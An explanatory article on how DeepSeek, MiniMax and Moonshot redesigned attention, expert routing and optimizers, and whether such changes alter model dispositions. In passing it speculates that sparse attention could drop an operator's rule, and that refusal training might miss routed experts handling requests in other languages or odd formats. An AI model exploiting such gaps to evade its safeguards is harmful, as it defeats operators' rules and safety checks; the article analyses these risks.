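# Architecture and optimizer differences in Chinese frontier AI models, and whether they change how the models behave

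## What would it mean for a model's design to change its behaviour?

A large language model is a neural network that predicts text one piece at a time. Until recently, almost every leading model used the same basic design, the transformer, which Google researchers published in 2017, and the same kind of training rule, a version of the Adam optimizer. Several Chinese laboratories have since departed from both. DeepSeek compresses and thins out the part of the transformer that looks back at earlier text, MiniMax and Moonshot AI have built models that replace much of that part with a running memory, and Moonshot trains with a newer optimizer, Muon. The main attraction of these changes is that they make it cheaper to train models and process long documents. Whether they also change how a model behaves, such as how readily it flatters a user or helps with a dangerous request, is a separate question.

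### How a language model works and learns

A tokenizer cuts text into tokens, which are words or fragments of words, and the model looks up a vector, a list of numbers, for each one. The vectors pass through a series of layers, several dozen in a large model. In each layer, an attention step adds information from earlier tokens to each token's vector, and a feed-forward network then transforms each vector separately. Many recent models split that network into parallel "experts" and send each token through only a few of them. After the last layer, the model assigns a probability to every token in its vocabulary. To write an answer, the software draws a token from those probabilities, adds it to the text and runs the model again.

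The mechanics of attention matter here because so many of the Chinese redesigns change them. From each token's vector the layer computes three further vectors: a query, a key and a value. It compares the current token's query q with the key k of every token so far and turns the comparisons into shares that add up to 1:

share of token i = exp(q · kᵢ / √d) / Σⱼ exp(q · kⱼ / √d)

where d is the length of the key vector. The output is the average of the values, weighted by those shares. A pronoun can in this way draw on the noun it stands for, hundreds of words back. The keys and values of earlier tokens stay the same as the text grows, so the software stores them in what engineers call the KV cache. The cache lengthens with every token, and each new token needs a comparison with all of it, which is why long texts are expensive.

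A layer's computation depends on its weights, which are adjustable numbers that start out random. A large model has billions of them. In pretraining, the model predicts the next token in trillions of tokens of text, and the loss measures its error as the negative logarithm of the probability it gave to the token that actually came next. The loss is 0.69 for a probability of one half and 4.6 for a probability of one in a hundred. The gradient is how much the loss would rise or fall for a small change in each weight, and the optimizer uses it to update the weights. The simplest optimizer subtracts a small multiple of the gradient from the weights. AdamW, long the standard, scales the step for each weight separately according to the recent size of its gradients, while Muon treats each matrix of weights as a whole.

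Pretraining produces a model that continues text. To turn it into an assistant, developers fine-tune it on examples of good answers and then apply reinforcement learning, in which the model writes answers, a grader scores them, and training makes high-scoring answers more likely. The objective, meaning what training rewards, therefore changes from stage to stage.

The architecture determines what the network can compute and which computations it can do efficiently. The optimizer affects how the weights change during training, from their random starting values to their final ones. Neither contains anything about flattery or weapons, which the model learns about from the data and the training objective. If design changes how a model behaves, it must do so indirectly, by affecting which patterns the model learns from the same data and objective.

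### Ability and tendency

*A Battery for AI Propensity Measurement* (2026) uses "capabilities" for what a system can do and "propensities" for what it tends to do. A disposition is a propensity that holds across situations. A model that could explain how to make a nerve agent but reliably declines has the capability but not the disposition. *Capabilities Ain't All You Need* (2026) counts biases, stylistic preferences, personality-like traits and value alignment as propensities, and reports that capabilities and propensities together predict a system's performance better than capabilities alone. The two also need to be measured differently, because more skill at arithmetic is never a handicap, while a task may require some caution but suffer from too much. *A Battery for AI Propensity Measurement* therefore puts propensities on a scale from −3 to +3 and gives test items a lower and an upper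 bound.

A change in a model's abilities can look like a change in its tendencies. Suppose a model with a compressed memory loses a safety instruction from 50,000 tokens earlier and then complies with a request it should have refused. An evaluator would be right to record worse behaviour, but the model may be as inclined to follow instructions as it was before. It complied because it could no longer retrieve the rule. The remedy would be a better memory, and more refusal training might not help.

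### Independence, and an old test of it

Whether design changes behaviour matters in practice because different models may make the same mistakes. If a hospital checks one model's advice against another's, or a society relies on a dozen rival models, this protects them only to the extent that the models fail on different occasions. Rival laboratories train on overlapping web text with similar objectives, so design may be one of the few remaining sources of independence between their models.

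Software engineers once had a similar hope for N-version programming, in which several teams write the same program separately, all the versions run at once, and the system uses the majority answer. If each of three versions fails on one input in a thousand and the failures are independent, two of them will fail together on about three inputs in a million. Airbus used a two-program variant in the slat and flap controls of the A310.

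In 1986 Knight and Leveson tested the assumption in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming*. Twenty-seven students, nine at the University of Virginia and eighteen at the University of California, Irvine, each wrote a Pascal program from the same specification, with instructions not to discuss the work with one another. The program had to read simulated radar echoes, check fifteen mostly geometric conditions and decide whether to launch an interceptor. Each program first had to pass 200 random cases, with a fresh set for each program so that the screening would not filter out shared faults. Each then faced a million more cases, for which a well-tested reference program supplied the right answers. Six programs never failed, and 23 of the 27 were right on more than 99.9% of the inputs.

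Two or more programs failed together on 1,255 inputs. If the programs had failed independently, there would have been about 127 such inputs, according to Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming?* (2026), a blog post that reworks the figures. The observed count is 100 standard deviations above the expected one, and on two inputs eight programs failed together. The same faults appeared in programs from both universities. Four programmers, for example, compared the cosines of angles instead of the angles themselves, which works in exact arithmetic but goes wrong at limited precision.

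Some of the joint failures had no such common mistake behind them. In *Analysis of faults in an N-version software experiment*, Brilliant, Knight and Leveson (1990) traced each failure to its fault and found that programs with quite different errors sometimes failed together, because certain inputs are hard to handle at several points in the problem. They judged that minor differences in the development environment would do little to prevent this. Knight and Leveson had cautioned that they had tested only one application and that voting might still help, though less than theory predicts. Advocates of the method attacked their paper anyway, and the pair protested in *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment* that some critics had misdescribed what they did.

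Language models have made the experiment easier to repeat. In *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*, Ron, Baudry and Monperrus (2026) gave the original specification to 23 models inside five coding tools and obtained 48 programs that passed the original 200-case screen. Two or more of these programs failed together on 429 of a million inputs, compared with the 115 expected if failures were independent. Of the 158 pairs of programs from different tools in which both programs had some failures, 87 failed on exactly the same inputs. Usually the programs had taken a shortcut, computing the circle through three points when the task needed the smallest circle enclosing them. Voting in groups of three still reduced the average number of failures from 387 for a single program to 131, and the worst case from 10,469 to 419. It protected against one very bad program, but it did not prevent failures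 on a block of about 400 inputs where many programs shared a fault.

A broader study, *A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code* (Nogueira, Pattabiraman and colleagues, 2026), supports the same conclusion. It tested twelve models, many of them small or older, on 224 programming problems. Majority voting among three solutions achieved 43% of the improvement expected if the solutions failed independently, and 27% when all three came from one model, so mixing models helped.

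Outside programming, *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) examined multiple-choice questions that two models both got wrong. On one leaderboard of 71 models, the pair chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, against 33% by chance. On another, with 349 open models, pairs with the same base architecture agreed about 8 percentage points more often. This difference may not come from the architecture itself, because models with the same architecture often descend from the same pretrained model and so share its data too. More accurate models also chose the same wrong answer more often, even across architectures and companies.

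### The causes as a sum

All these comparisons mix up the ways in which models differ. It helps to write the candidates down as a sum:

behaviour score = data + objective + architecture + optimizer + seed + interactions

The score could be the share of harmful requests that a model refuses. Each term is the difference that one factor makes to the score, relative to some baseline model. The seed is the random starting point of a training run, which usually sets both the initial weights and the order of the data. The interactions are cases where the effect of one factor depends on another, such as when an optimizer works well with one architecture but not with another. Writing the score as a sum does not imply that the terms are similar in size, or that any of them is large.

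Two commercial models differ in architecture, data, objective and optimizer all at once, so comparing them cannot show which of these caused a difference in behaviour. To isolate the effect of architecture, an experimenter has to train two networks that differ only in architecture, and repeat the comparison with several random seeds.

Itzhak, Belinkov and Stanovsky (2025), in *Planted in Pretraining, Swayed by Finetuning*, partly separate the effects of pretraining and fine-tuning on 32 cognitive biases, such as preferring a treatment with a 90% survival rate to one with a 10% mortality rate. They fine-tuned two pretrained models, OLMo-7B and T5-11B, on each of two instruction datasets, using three seeds per combination. The resulting models resembled each other more when they shared a pretrained base than when they shared fine-tuning data. On a standard clustering measure, where 1 means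 perfect grouping and 0 means none, grouping the models by base scored 0.10 and grouping them by fine-tuning data scored 0.03. Both scores are low, and only the score for the base was distinguishable from chance. The two bases also differ in both architecture and pretraining text, so the experiment cannot show how much of the effect comes from architecture.

### Many solutions to one training problem

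A model's design could change its behaviour even with the data held fixed, because the data do not determine what the network learns. Two equations in three unknowns can have infinitely many solutions, and something similar holds for a network with a great many weights. *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning* (D'Amour, Heller and colleagues, 2020), the standard treatment of the problem, calls a training pipeline underspecified if it could return many different models that do equally well on new examples of the kind they were trained on. Those models may behave differently on other kinds of input. Which one training returns depends partly on luck and partly on the set-up's inductive bias, its tendency to favour some solutions over others that fit equally well. Architecture and optimizer both contribute to that bias.

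Chance differences in training can change a model's behaviour even when its design stays the same. D'Amour and colleagues took five copies of BERT, an early language model from Google, that differed only in the random seed used in pretraining, and fine-tuned each one twenty times to judge whether one sentence follows from another. On the ordinary test, all hundred results fell between 83.4% and 84.4%. The results varied much more on tests built to expose shortcuts, such as assuming that sentences with the same words agree. On a test of social stereotypes, the five copies' overall scores spanned 3.35 points, more than the gap between the top six models on the test's public leaderboard, even though those six differed in size, architecture and training data. The scores varied more on the part measuring stereotypes than on the part measuring how well a model tells sensible sentences from nonsense,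 which is closer to the training task. Training constrains the behaviour it measures more tightly than other behaviour, and a model's dispositions are often not among the things it measures.

The same paper includes a small test of architecture itself. The team trained models to predict kidney injury from hospital records, using three kinds of recurrent network and five random seeds for each. All fifteen models predicted about equally well on ordinary records. When the team shifted the times of day in the records, how far performance fell varied with both the kind of network and the seed. D'Amour and colleagues concluded that the result of a single stress test applies only to the trained model tested, not to its architecture or learning algorithm in general.

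### How much chance alone can do

Later work has measured the seed term in language models, and the results depend on what is measured. *PolyPythias* (Van der Wal, Lesci and Müller-Eberstein, 2025) compared fifty pretraining runs of models with 14 million to 410 million parameters (weights) and found that training was highly consistent across runs, apart from a few outliers. *Convergence and Divergence of Language Models under Different Random Seeds* (Fehlauer, Mahowald and Pimentel, 2025) found that runs agree sooner and more reliably on frequent words than on rare ones, and that larger models converge again late in training while small ones never do. This gives some reason to expect less seed noise at commercial scale, at least in how models predict text.

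*Pre-training under infinite compute* (2025) reports that the final loss of a 300-million-parameter model had a standard deviation of 0.0076 when only the initial weights changed, 0.0072 when only the data order changed, and 0.0082 when both did. If the two sources of variation were independent and additive, changing both would have given about 0.0105. The estimates are rough, with five runs each, but they suggest that any small disturbance is enough to make training end at a different point.

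Test scores vary more between training runs than the loss does. *Physics of Language Models* (Allen-Zhu, 2025) reports that random initialization and data shuffling shift accuracy by 2–4% in models of 1.3 billion parameters trained on 100 billion tokens, a common size for academic comparisons of architectures. Many published advantages of one design over another are no larger than this. *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language* (2026) reports a sampling error of ±3.4 points on its 1,000-question test, and variation between training runs roughly twice as large.

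The nearest figure for how much a disposition varies between training runs comes from Fraser, Dawkins and colleagues (2025), in *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency*. They fine-tuned small models on harmless data, five times each with different seeds, and counted how many of 440 unsafe requests the resulting models fulfilled. In the most extreme case, the share ranged from 73% to 82% between runs with identical data and settings, though part of that spread comes from randomness in generating the answers. Fine-tuning made the models less safe in every run, but the size of the effect varied.

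Suppose an experimenter trains three models with architecture A and three with architecture B on the same data, and measures how often each abandons a correct answer when a user objects. The averages are 41% and 44%, and scores for runs that differ only in random seed have a standard deviation of 2 points. Each average then has a standard error of 2/√3, or about 1.15 points, and the difference between the averages has a standard error of √(1.15² + 1.15²), or about 1.6 points. The 3-point gap is less than twice that. If the standard deviation is estimated from these six runs, the 95% confidence interval for the true gap runs from about −1.5 to +7.5 points, which includes zero.

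The result therefore leaves open whether architecture has an effect, since a true gap of 5 points would fit the numbers at least as well as a gap of zero. To have an 80% chance of detecting a real 3-point difference, the experimenter would need about eight runs of each design. A comparison of two released models includes only one run of each. The standard error would then be 2.8 points, and there would be no way to estimate it from the data.

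## What did DeepSeek change in attention and experts?

DeepSeek publishes technical reports on its main models, so outsiders can trace which computations it has changed. Most of its changes to attention are meant to reduce how much of the earlier text the model stores and reads, which could affect behaviour. Suppose a law firm opens a conversation with the rule that the assistant must never name a client, and the conversation grows to 128,000 tokens. A standard transformer compares every new token's query with the rule's keys in every layer, so the rule is always accessible, even if it receives very little attention. Some of DeepSeek's newer designs no longer guarantee that access.

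### One small vector per token

A transformer layer runs attention many times in parallel, and each run, called a head, has its own queries, keys and values. DeepSeek-V3, released in December 2024, has 61 layers with 128 heads each. For every head, a standard cache would hold a key and a value of 128 numbers each, or 2 × 128 × 128 = 32,768 numbers per token in each layer.

Other laboratories had already reduced this by letting several heads share one set of keys and values, a method called grouped-query attention. According to *A Review of DeepSeek Models' Key Innovative Techniques* (2025), sharing of this kind performs worse than giving each head its own. DeepSeek's alternative, multi-head latent attention (MLA), first appeared in DeepSeek-V2. The *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024) sets it out in these steps, where h is the token's vector and each W is a learned matrix:

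compress: c = W₁h

recover the keys: k = W₂c

recover the values: v = W₃c

add a position key: r = rotate(W₄h)

In V3, h has 7,168 numbers, c has 512 and r has 64. The cache keeps only c and r, which is 576 numbers instead of 32,768, a 57-fold reduction. With two bytes per number and 61 layers, that makes 70,272 bytes per token. *Understanding Bottlenecks for Efficiently Serving LLM Inference With KV Offloading* (2026) also gives 70 KB, and puts comparable models with grouped-query attention at 192 to 328 KB. For a text of 128,000 tokens, V3 needs about 9 GB of cache, while full keys and values would take more than 500 GB.

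The model can compute attention scores directly from the stored vectors, without rebuilding 128 keys for every earlier token each time it writes a new one. The score between a query q and a key is q · (W₂c), which equals (W₂ᵀq) · c, so the software can apply W₂ᵀ once to the query and compare the result with each stored vector c. The matrix that recovers the values merges into the output step in the same way (*LIMINAL*, 2025).

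DeepSeek needs the position key because of this shortcut. Models of this kind mark word order by rotating each query and key by an angle that depends on its position in the text. If DeepSeek rotated the recovered keys, a different rotation for each token would sit between q and W₂, and the two would no longer merge. DeepSeek therefore puts the position information into a separate 64-number key that all the heads share.

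DeepSeek says it uses MLA to make inference, or running the finished model, more efficient, and reports performance comparable to standard attention. With MLA, every new token can still attend to the law firm's rule in every layer. But within a layer, all the heads must get their information about each of the rule's tokens from the same 512 numbers, plus the token's position. If the compression matrix discards some detail of a token, no later token can recover it from that layer. Training shapes the compression to keep what helps predict text, so it could lose a distinction that matters for safety but seldom for prediction. Nothing in the V3 report suggests that this happens.

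### Reading 2,048 tokens out of 128,000

MLA makes each stored token smaller, but the model still compares each new token with all of them. DeepSeek-V3.2, from December 2025, adds a selection step called DeepSeek Sparse Attention. A small scoring network, the "lightning indexer", ranks the earlier tokens, and the layer applies its full attention only to the top 2,048. *DeepSeek-V3.2* (2025) gives the score of an earlier token s for the current token t as

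I(t, s) = Σⱼ w(t, j) · max(0, q(t, j) · k(s))

where j runs over the indexer's own heads. The layer computes the small queries q and the weights w from the current token, and the small key k from the earlier one. If an indexer with two heads produces the products 3 and −1, with weights 0.5 and 0.8, the score is 0.5 × 3 + 0.8 × 0 = 1.5. Negative matches count as zero.

In a text of 128K (131,072) tokens, 2,048 tokens are 1.6% of the total. Each layer selects again for every new token, so one layer can attend to tokens that another skipped. The model skips nothing in texts shorter than 2,048 tokens.

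The purpose is again to reduce computation. At the end of a 128K-token text, the main attention step processes 1/64 as many tokens as before. The indexer still scans the entire text, but it has few heads and works at low numerical precision, so each comparison takes little compute.

DeepSeek added the indexer to an existing model, V3.1-Terminus, in two stages. It first froze the model and trained only the indexer, for 1,000 steps, to imitate full attention. For each token, it added up the attention shares from all the heads, rescaled the totals to sum to 1, and penalised the indexer for any difference between its own distribution and the result. It then switched the selection on and trained the whole system on a further 944 billion tokens. In this stage, the indexer still learned only by imitating attention, while the rest of the model learned only from predicting text.

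An indexer that copied full attention exactly would protect the law firm's rule fairly well. Suppose one of the 128 heads gives a token in the rule a sixteenth of its attention and the other 127 give it none. The token's share of the combined attention is then 1/16 × 1/128, or 1/2,048. Since all the shares add up to 1, at most 2,048 tokens can have a share that large, so the indexer keeps the token. It would drop only tokens that get less than a sixteenth of every head's attention.

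The indexer may copy the main attention imperfectly, and its training makes some of the errors hard to correct. In the second stage, DeepSeek compares the indexer with the main attention only on the tokens that the indexer has selected. If the indexer wrongly leaves out the law firm's rule for some query, the comparison leaves it out too, so that query provides no training signal to correct the omission. The rule may still have an indirect influence, because tokens near the start of the conversation attended to it, and their vectors carry some of its content to later tokens that attend to them.

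DeepSeek found no substantial loss of performance compared with V3.1-Terminus. There is some outside evidence on how restricted reading affects accuracy, though it comes from a different method and different models. In *Language Models Can Control Their Own Attention*, Ho, Ahmad and colleagues (2026) prompted Google's Gemma-4-31B and Alibaba's Qwen-3.6-27B to state which chunks of a long text they needed at each point, and hid the other chunks. Across 15 tasks, the models attended to about half of the earlier tokens, and hiding the chunks alone lowered accuracy by about 2 points. Neither model was trained for this, so a model trained with selection may well lose less.

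Results also varied widely between the tasks behind the average. Compared with its ordinary mode, Qwen fell from 96% to 88% on questions about several documents and rose from 63% to 82% on questions about code repositories. In a choice that matters for the law firm, Ho and colleagues designed their software to always keep the user's question and the instructions visible. DeepSeek's selection has no such exemption, so an operator's rule has to compete with every other token in the conversation to be selected.

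### Sharp and blurred reading in V4

DeepSeek-V4, released as a preview in 2026, comes in two sizes, Pro with 1.6 trillion parameters and Flash with 284 billion. Both accept texts of a million tokens. At that length the cache and the indexer's scan themselves become a burden, so V4 merges neighbouring tokens before attending to them. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) describes two kinds of attention layer, which alternate through most of the network.

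The first kind uses compressed sparse attention. It produces one entry of 512 numbers for every four tokens, and that entry serves as both key and value. The entries overlap, so each draws on eight tokens, its own four and the four before. Learned weights decide how much each token contributes to each of the 512 numbers, so one number might come mostly from the word "never" and another mostly from "client". An indexer like V3.2's then ranks the entries, and the layer reads the top 1,024 in Pro or the top 512 in Flash.

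Layers of the second kind use heavily compressed attention, which merges each block of 128 tokens into one entry, without overlap, and reads every entry. In a text of a million tokens, a sparse layer in Pro reads 1,024 of 250,000 entries, or 0.4%, while a heavily compressed layer reads all of its roughly 7,800 entries.

Both kinds also read the most recent 128 tokens uncompressed. DeepSeek says it added this window because a token cannot read its own block, which would include later tokens, and because recent tokens are usually the most relevant.

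In the law firm example, V4 partly restores the guaranteed access to the confidentiality rule that V3.2 removed. A sparse layer can attend to the rule directly and in detail, but only if the indexer selects it. A heavily compressed layer always attends to the rule, but only through an entry that also covers about a hundred other tokens. That entry might preserve the fact that the rule exists but lose an exception in its second clause, depending on what the model learned to keep during training.

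V4 also lets a head's attention shares add up to less than 1. In ordinary attention, the shares always add up to 1, even when none of the tokens are useful to the head. V4 adds a learned term to the denominator of the attention formula, so in that case the shares can all fall almost to zero.

With a million tokens of context, V4-Pro uses 27% of V3.2's computation per token and 10% of its cache, even though it activates more parameters. Flash uses 10% of V3.2's computation per token and 7% of its cache. DeepSeek wants to use long contexts for long agent tasks, for analysing many documents at once and for longer chains of reasoning.

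On MRCR, a test of finding particular passages in a very long conversation, V4's accuracy holds steady up to 128K tokens and then declines. At a million tokens, V4-Pro scores 83.5, between Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro at 76.3 and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 at 92.9. These scores don't establish that compression causes the decline. V4-Pro scores 44.7 when it answers without reasoning first, a larger difference than the gap between the three models. The models also differ in training data and many other ways.

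### Fewer independent looks in V4.1-Flash

The next version, V4.1-Flash, was released in September 2026. Its main network has 552 billion parameters, about twice as many as V4-Flash's, but its long-range cache takes only 890 bytes per token, about a quarter as much. V3 needed 79 times as much as V4.1-Flash. According to *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash* (2026), stored caches had become a main obstacle to making agents cheaper, because agents read far more text than they write.

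DeepSeek gets part of the saving by dividing the 40 layers into two halves, which it calls a causal encoder and a decoder. When the model reads a prompt, most tokens pass through only the first 20 layers. The upper 20 layers all take their long-range keys and values from the output of layer 20. In an ordinary transformer, each layer makes its own from the output of the layer below. Reading the prompt therefore activates 8 billion parameters per token, while writing an answer activates 16 billion. The law firm's rule passes through only 20 layers before the upper layers use it. DeepSeek reports performance comparable to that of a model without the division.

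The rest comes from sharing between layers under the new scheme, Compressed Sparse Attention 2. The first two layers attend only to the most recent 128 tokens. Of the other 38, four build their own long-range cache and make their own selection from it, four reuse an earlier layer's cache but make a new selection, and 30 reuse both the cache and the selection.

The 890 bytes per token follow from these settings. Each stored entry has 512 four-bit numbers and 32 one-byte scale factors, which take 288 bytes, and its indexer key adds 68, for a total of 356. Three of the four caches hold one entry for every two tokens, and the fourth holds one for every token. That makes 2.5 entries per token, and 2.5 × 356 = 890 bytes.

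So V4.1-Flash makes eight selections for each new token, where V3.2 made 61. Five of the eight are in the upper half of the network. The first of these five scans the whole text and puts up to 16,384 positions into a candidate pool, and the other four choose only from that pool. If the pool leaves out the law firm's rule, none of the upper 20 layers can read it directly. V4.1-Flash also lacks V4's heavily compressed layers, which read every part of the text, though in less detail.

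Sharing selections between layers leaves fewer chances to correct a mistake. As a rough calculation, suppose each selection, and the pool, independently misses a needed rule one time in ten. In V3.2, the chance that all 61 layers miss it would be negligible. In V4.1-Flash, the three selections in the lower half and the one pool in the upper half would all miss it about once in 10,000 tokens. Real errors are unlikely to be independent, as experiments with N-version programming found for software, so both figures are too optimistic, but the direction of the difference is still clear.

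V4.1-Flash also saves computation by resuming stored conversations approximately. Resuming one exactly would require reprocessing 128 tokens for every layer, because each layer's window draws on the window of the layer below. V4.1-Flash reprocesses only the last 128 tokens, so the same conversation can produce slightly different internal values depending on where the stored part ended. DeepSeek found that this had a negligible effect on the quality of answers.

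DeepSeek saw no systematic loss of ability in its own evaluations, but warns that selection errors and approximate reconstruction may still hurt performance in cases it did not test. On LongBench-V2, a set of questions about long documents, the base version of V4.1-Flash scores 45.2 and that of V4-Flash 44.7. This is somewhat reassuring, but DeepSeek also improved the training data between the two, which could hide a small loss from the architecture. The published results cover knowledge, reasoning, coding, images and agent tasks, but not flattery or how often the model keeps to an operator's rule late in a conversation.

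V4.1-Flash also used selection from the start of training, a difference from its predecessors that bears on dispositions. V3.2 had learned nearly everything under full attention before DeepSeek introduced selection, and V4 used full attention for at least its first trillion training tokens. If a restricted view of the text changes which patterns a model learns, rather than which ones it can use afterwards, the effect should be easier to find in a model like V4.1-Flash.

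### Four streams between the layers

V4 also altered the connections between layers, and here cost was not the motive. In a standard transformer, each attention step or feed-forward network adds its output to the token's vector and passes on the sum. This addition, the residual connection, keeps information from early layers available to later ones. V4 replaces the single vector with four parallel ones and updates them by the rule

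new X = B·X + C·F(A·X)

where X is the stack of four vectors and F is the attention step or expert network. A blends the four into one input for F, C distributes the output of F among them, and B mixes the four with one another. The model computes all three partly from the token's own content, so the mixing changes from token to token.

An earlier form of this idea, called hyper-connections, put no limits on B, and DeepSeek found that training often became numerically unstable in models with many layers. Amplification compounds across layers, so if B enlarges a signal by 10% at each of 61 steps, the signal grows about 335-fold. DeepSeek's version, manifold-constrained hyper-connections, requires B to have no negative entries and each of its rows and columns to add up to 1. Such a matrix can average the four vectors but cannot amplify them, and the same is true of the product of many such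 matrices. To obtain one, the model starts with unrestricted numbers, makes them positive with the exponential function, and rescales the columns and rows in turn, 20 times.

DeepSeek says it made the change to stabilize training and make the model more capable. The change affects how information travels through the network, which may affect which patterns are easy to learn, but the equations give no reason to expect a more cautious or more flattering model. In V4.1-Flash, DeepSeek adjusted the scheme so that each step uses the blending weights A from the step before, which halves the memory traffic when the model runs.

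### Many small experts

DeepSeek's other long-standing change is to the parallel experts in the feed-forward step, a design called a mixture of experts. A router picks only a few experts for each token, so the model can have many parameters but use only a small fraction of them at a time. V3 uses 37 billion of its 671 billion parameters per token, and V4-Pro uses 49 billion of its 1.6 trillion, about 3%.

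Early designs had few experts, often 8 or 16, and sent each token to one or two. *DeepSeekMoE* (Dai, Deng and colleagues, 2024) identifies two weaknesses. With so few experts, each must handle very different kinds of text and store unrelated knowledge in the same weights. Several experts also learn the same common knowledge, which wastes capacity.

DeepSeek addressed the first problem by splitting the experts into smaller ones. If a layer has 16 experts and each token uses two, there are 120 possible pairs. Splitting each expert into four, each a quarter of the size, gives 64 experts, and a token can use eight of them for the same amount of computation. That allows 4,426,165,368 combinations. V4-Pro chooses 6 of 384 experts in each layer, which allows about 4.3 trillion. The model can therefore use a much more specific set of weights for each token.

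To address the second problem, DeepSeek added shared experts, which process every token regardless of routing. They are meant to hold common knowledge so that the other experts can specialise. V4 has one shared expert in each layer.

The purpose was to get more ability from the same amount of computation. An early model with 16 billion parameters performed about as well as DeepSeek's ordinary 7-billion-parameter model while using about 40% of the computation. Both were trained on the same two trillion tokens.

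The router works by comparing vectors. Each expert i has a learned vector eᵢ, and in V3 its score for a token with vector u is

sᵢ = sigmoid(u · eᵢ)

where the sigmoid function squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1. The layer runs the experts with the highest scores, multiplies each output by that expert's share of the selected scores, and adds the results to the output of the shared expert. V4 makes an exception in its first three layers, where a fixed formula assigns experts according to the token's identity alone. There the word "bank" goes to the same experts in a sentence about rivers as in one about loans.

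Without a correction, a router tends to favour a few experts. Those experts get more training, improve and receive even more tokens, while the others learn little. Engineers call this routing collapse. Uneven use also wastes hardware, because the experts run on different chips and the busiest chip delays the rest. The usual remedy is to add a penalty for uneven use to the training loss, but a strong penalty interferes with learning to predict text.

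V3 relies mainly on a different method. It gives every expert an adjustable bonus, which counts when the router chooses experts but not when the layer weights their outputs. After each training step, the system lowers the bonus of overused experts and raises the bonus of underused ones by a small fixed amount (0.001 in V4). Suppose an overused expert scores 0.62 for a token and an underused one scores 0.60. Each step closes the gap by 0.002, so after eleven steps the router ranks the underused expert higher, though the layer still weights its output based on the original 0.60. A very small penalty remains to prevent extreme imbalance within a single text.

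Routing could let architecture affect a model's disposition in a way that ordinary networks do not. When developers train an ordinary model to refuse a dangerous request, the update can change weights that every later token will use. In a mixture of experts, each training example changes the common parts, such as the attention weights and the shared expert, but among the routed experts it changes only the ones its tokens passed through. If most safety examples are plain requests in English, the experts that handle them learn to support refusal. The same request in another language or an odd format might pass through experts that safety training has hardly changed. How much this matters depends on how far refusal relies on the routed experts, which DeepSeek's reports do not measure.

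They do contain evidence that routing affects reinforcement learning, the stage that shapes much of an assistant's behavior. DeepSeek generates answers with one piece of software and trains on them with another, and small numerical differences between the two can send the same token to different experts. Training then adjusts weights that did not produce the answer. *DeepSeek-V3.2* describes this as a source of instability. DeepSeek therefore records the experts used for each answer and forces the training software to use the same ones, a step it found crucial.

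Routing also caused trouble in V4's pretraining. The loss sometimes jumped, and DeepSeek traced the jumps to extreme values in the expert layers, which the router seemed to make worse. DeepSeek overcame the problem by temporarily using slightly older weights to choose experts than those in the rest of the network, and by capping the extreme values. *DeepSeek-V4* reports that why these fixes work remains poorly understood.

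### A lookup table for short phrases

V4.1-Flash adds another store of knowledge, a lookup table called Engram. At two points in the network, the model takes the last two, three and four tokens, converts each sequence into table addresses with a fixed formula, and retrieves the vectors stored there. A context-dependent gate then controls how much of the retrieved material is added to the token's vector.

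The tables hold 196 billion parameters, in addition to the 552 billion in the main network. Each of the two modules handles three phrase lengths, with eight tables per length, about 16 million rows per table and 256 numbers per row. Since the row addresses depend only on the text, the software can calculate them in advance and fetch the rows from cheaper memory while the model runs other computations.

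DeepSeek aims to separate memorising from computing, so that the layers don't have to reconstruct familiar names and stock phrases. The lookup uses so little context that the same four words retrieve the same vectors in a novel, a legal contract or an attempt to trick the model. Only the gate and the later layers can distinguish between these contexts. This could affect behaviour, because the tables could come to store some of the model's habitual reactions to set phrases, and the wording would then trigger those reactions before the model has taken account of the situation.

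## How do MiniMax and Moonshot replace attention with a running memory?

DeepSeek's designs store something for every stretch of text and save computation by reading only part of what they stored. In the hybrid models from MiniMax and Moonshot AI, the maker of the Kimi models, most layers keep no record of individual tokens. Each of these layers instead keeps one table of numbers, which it updates with every token it reads and which stays the same size however long the text gets. MiniMax has since dropped this design, while Moonshot has built its largest model around it.

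### A memory that does not grow

Linear attention leaves out the exponential and the division in the ordinary attention formula, and uses the raw product q · kᵢ as the weight on the value vᵢ. The sum can then be regrouped:

Σᵢ (q · kᵢ) vᵢ = (Σᵢ vᵢkᵢᵀ) q

Here vkᵀ is a matrix whose entry in row a and column b is the a-th number of v times the b-th number of k. The bracket on the right does not contain the query, so the layer can build it up as the text arrives, before it knows what later tokens will look for:

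write: Sₜ = Sₜ₋₁ + vₜkₜᵀ

read: outputₜ = Sₜqₜ

In Moonshot's models, each key and each value has 128 numbers, so the memory S of one head holds 128 × 128 = 16,384 numbers. The computation per token stays constant, so the total computation for a text grows in proportion to its length rather than the square of its length.

The drawback is that stored items interfere with one another. For example, a memory might store the value 10 under the key (1, 0) and the value 5 under the key (0.6, 0.8), where both keys have length 1. After both writes, S is 10 × (1, 0) + 5 × (0.6, 0.8) = (13, 4). A query equal to the first key returns 13 instead of 10, and a query equal to the second returns 0.6 × 13 + 0.8 × 4 = 11 instead of 5. Each answer is too high by 0.6 times the other value, because the dot product of the two keys is 0.6.

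Keys at right angles to each other would not interfere, but a 128-dimensional space can hold only 128 of them. Ordinary attention also mixes values, but its exponential can concentrate the weight on the best match. A token that scores 10 points higher than another gets about 22,000 times the weight.

### Erasing before writing

Blurring does most harm when a text corrects itself. If a contract sets a delivery date and an amendment changes it, both dates may go into the memory under nearly the same key, and plain linear attention returns their sum. The delta rule avoids this by first reading what the memory already returns for the new key, and then writing only the difference:

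Sₜ = Sₜ₋₁ + βₜ(vₜ − Sₜ₋₁kₜ)kₜᵀ

The layer computes the write strength β, usually between 0 and 1, from the current token. In the example, S is (10, 0) after the first write, and the second key already returns 6. The target is 5, so the difference is −1. With β = 1, the new memory is (10, 0) − (0.6, 0.8) = (9.4, −0.8). The second key now returns 5, and the first returns 9.4, much closer to 10 than before. If the two keys had been identical, the new value would have replaced the old one.

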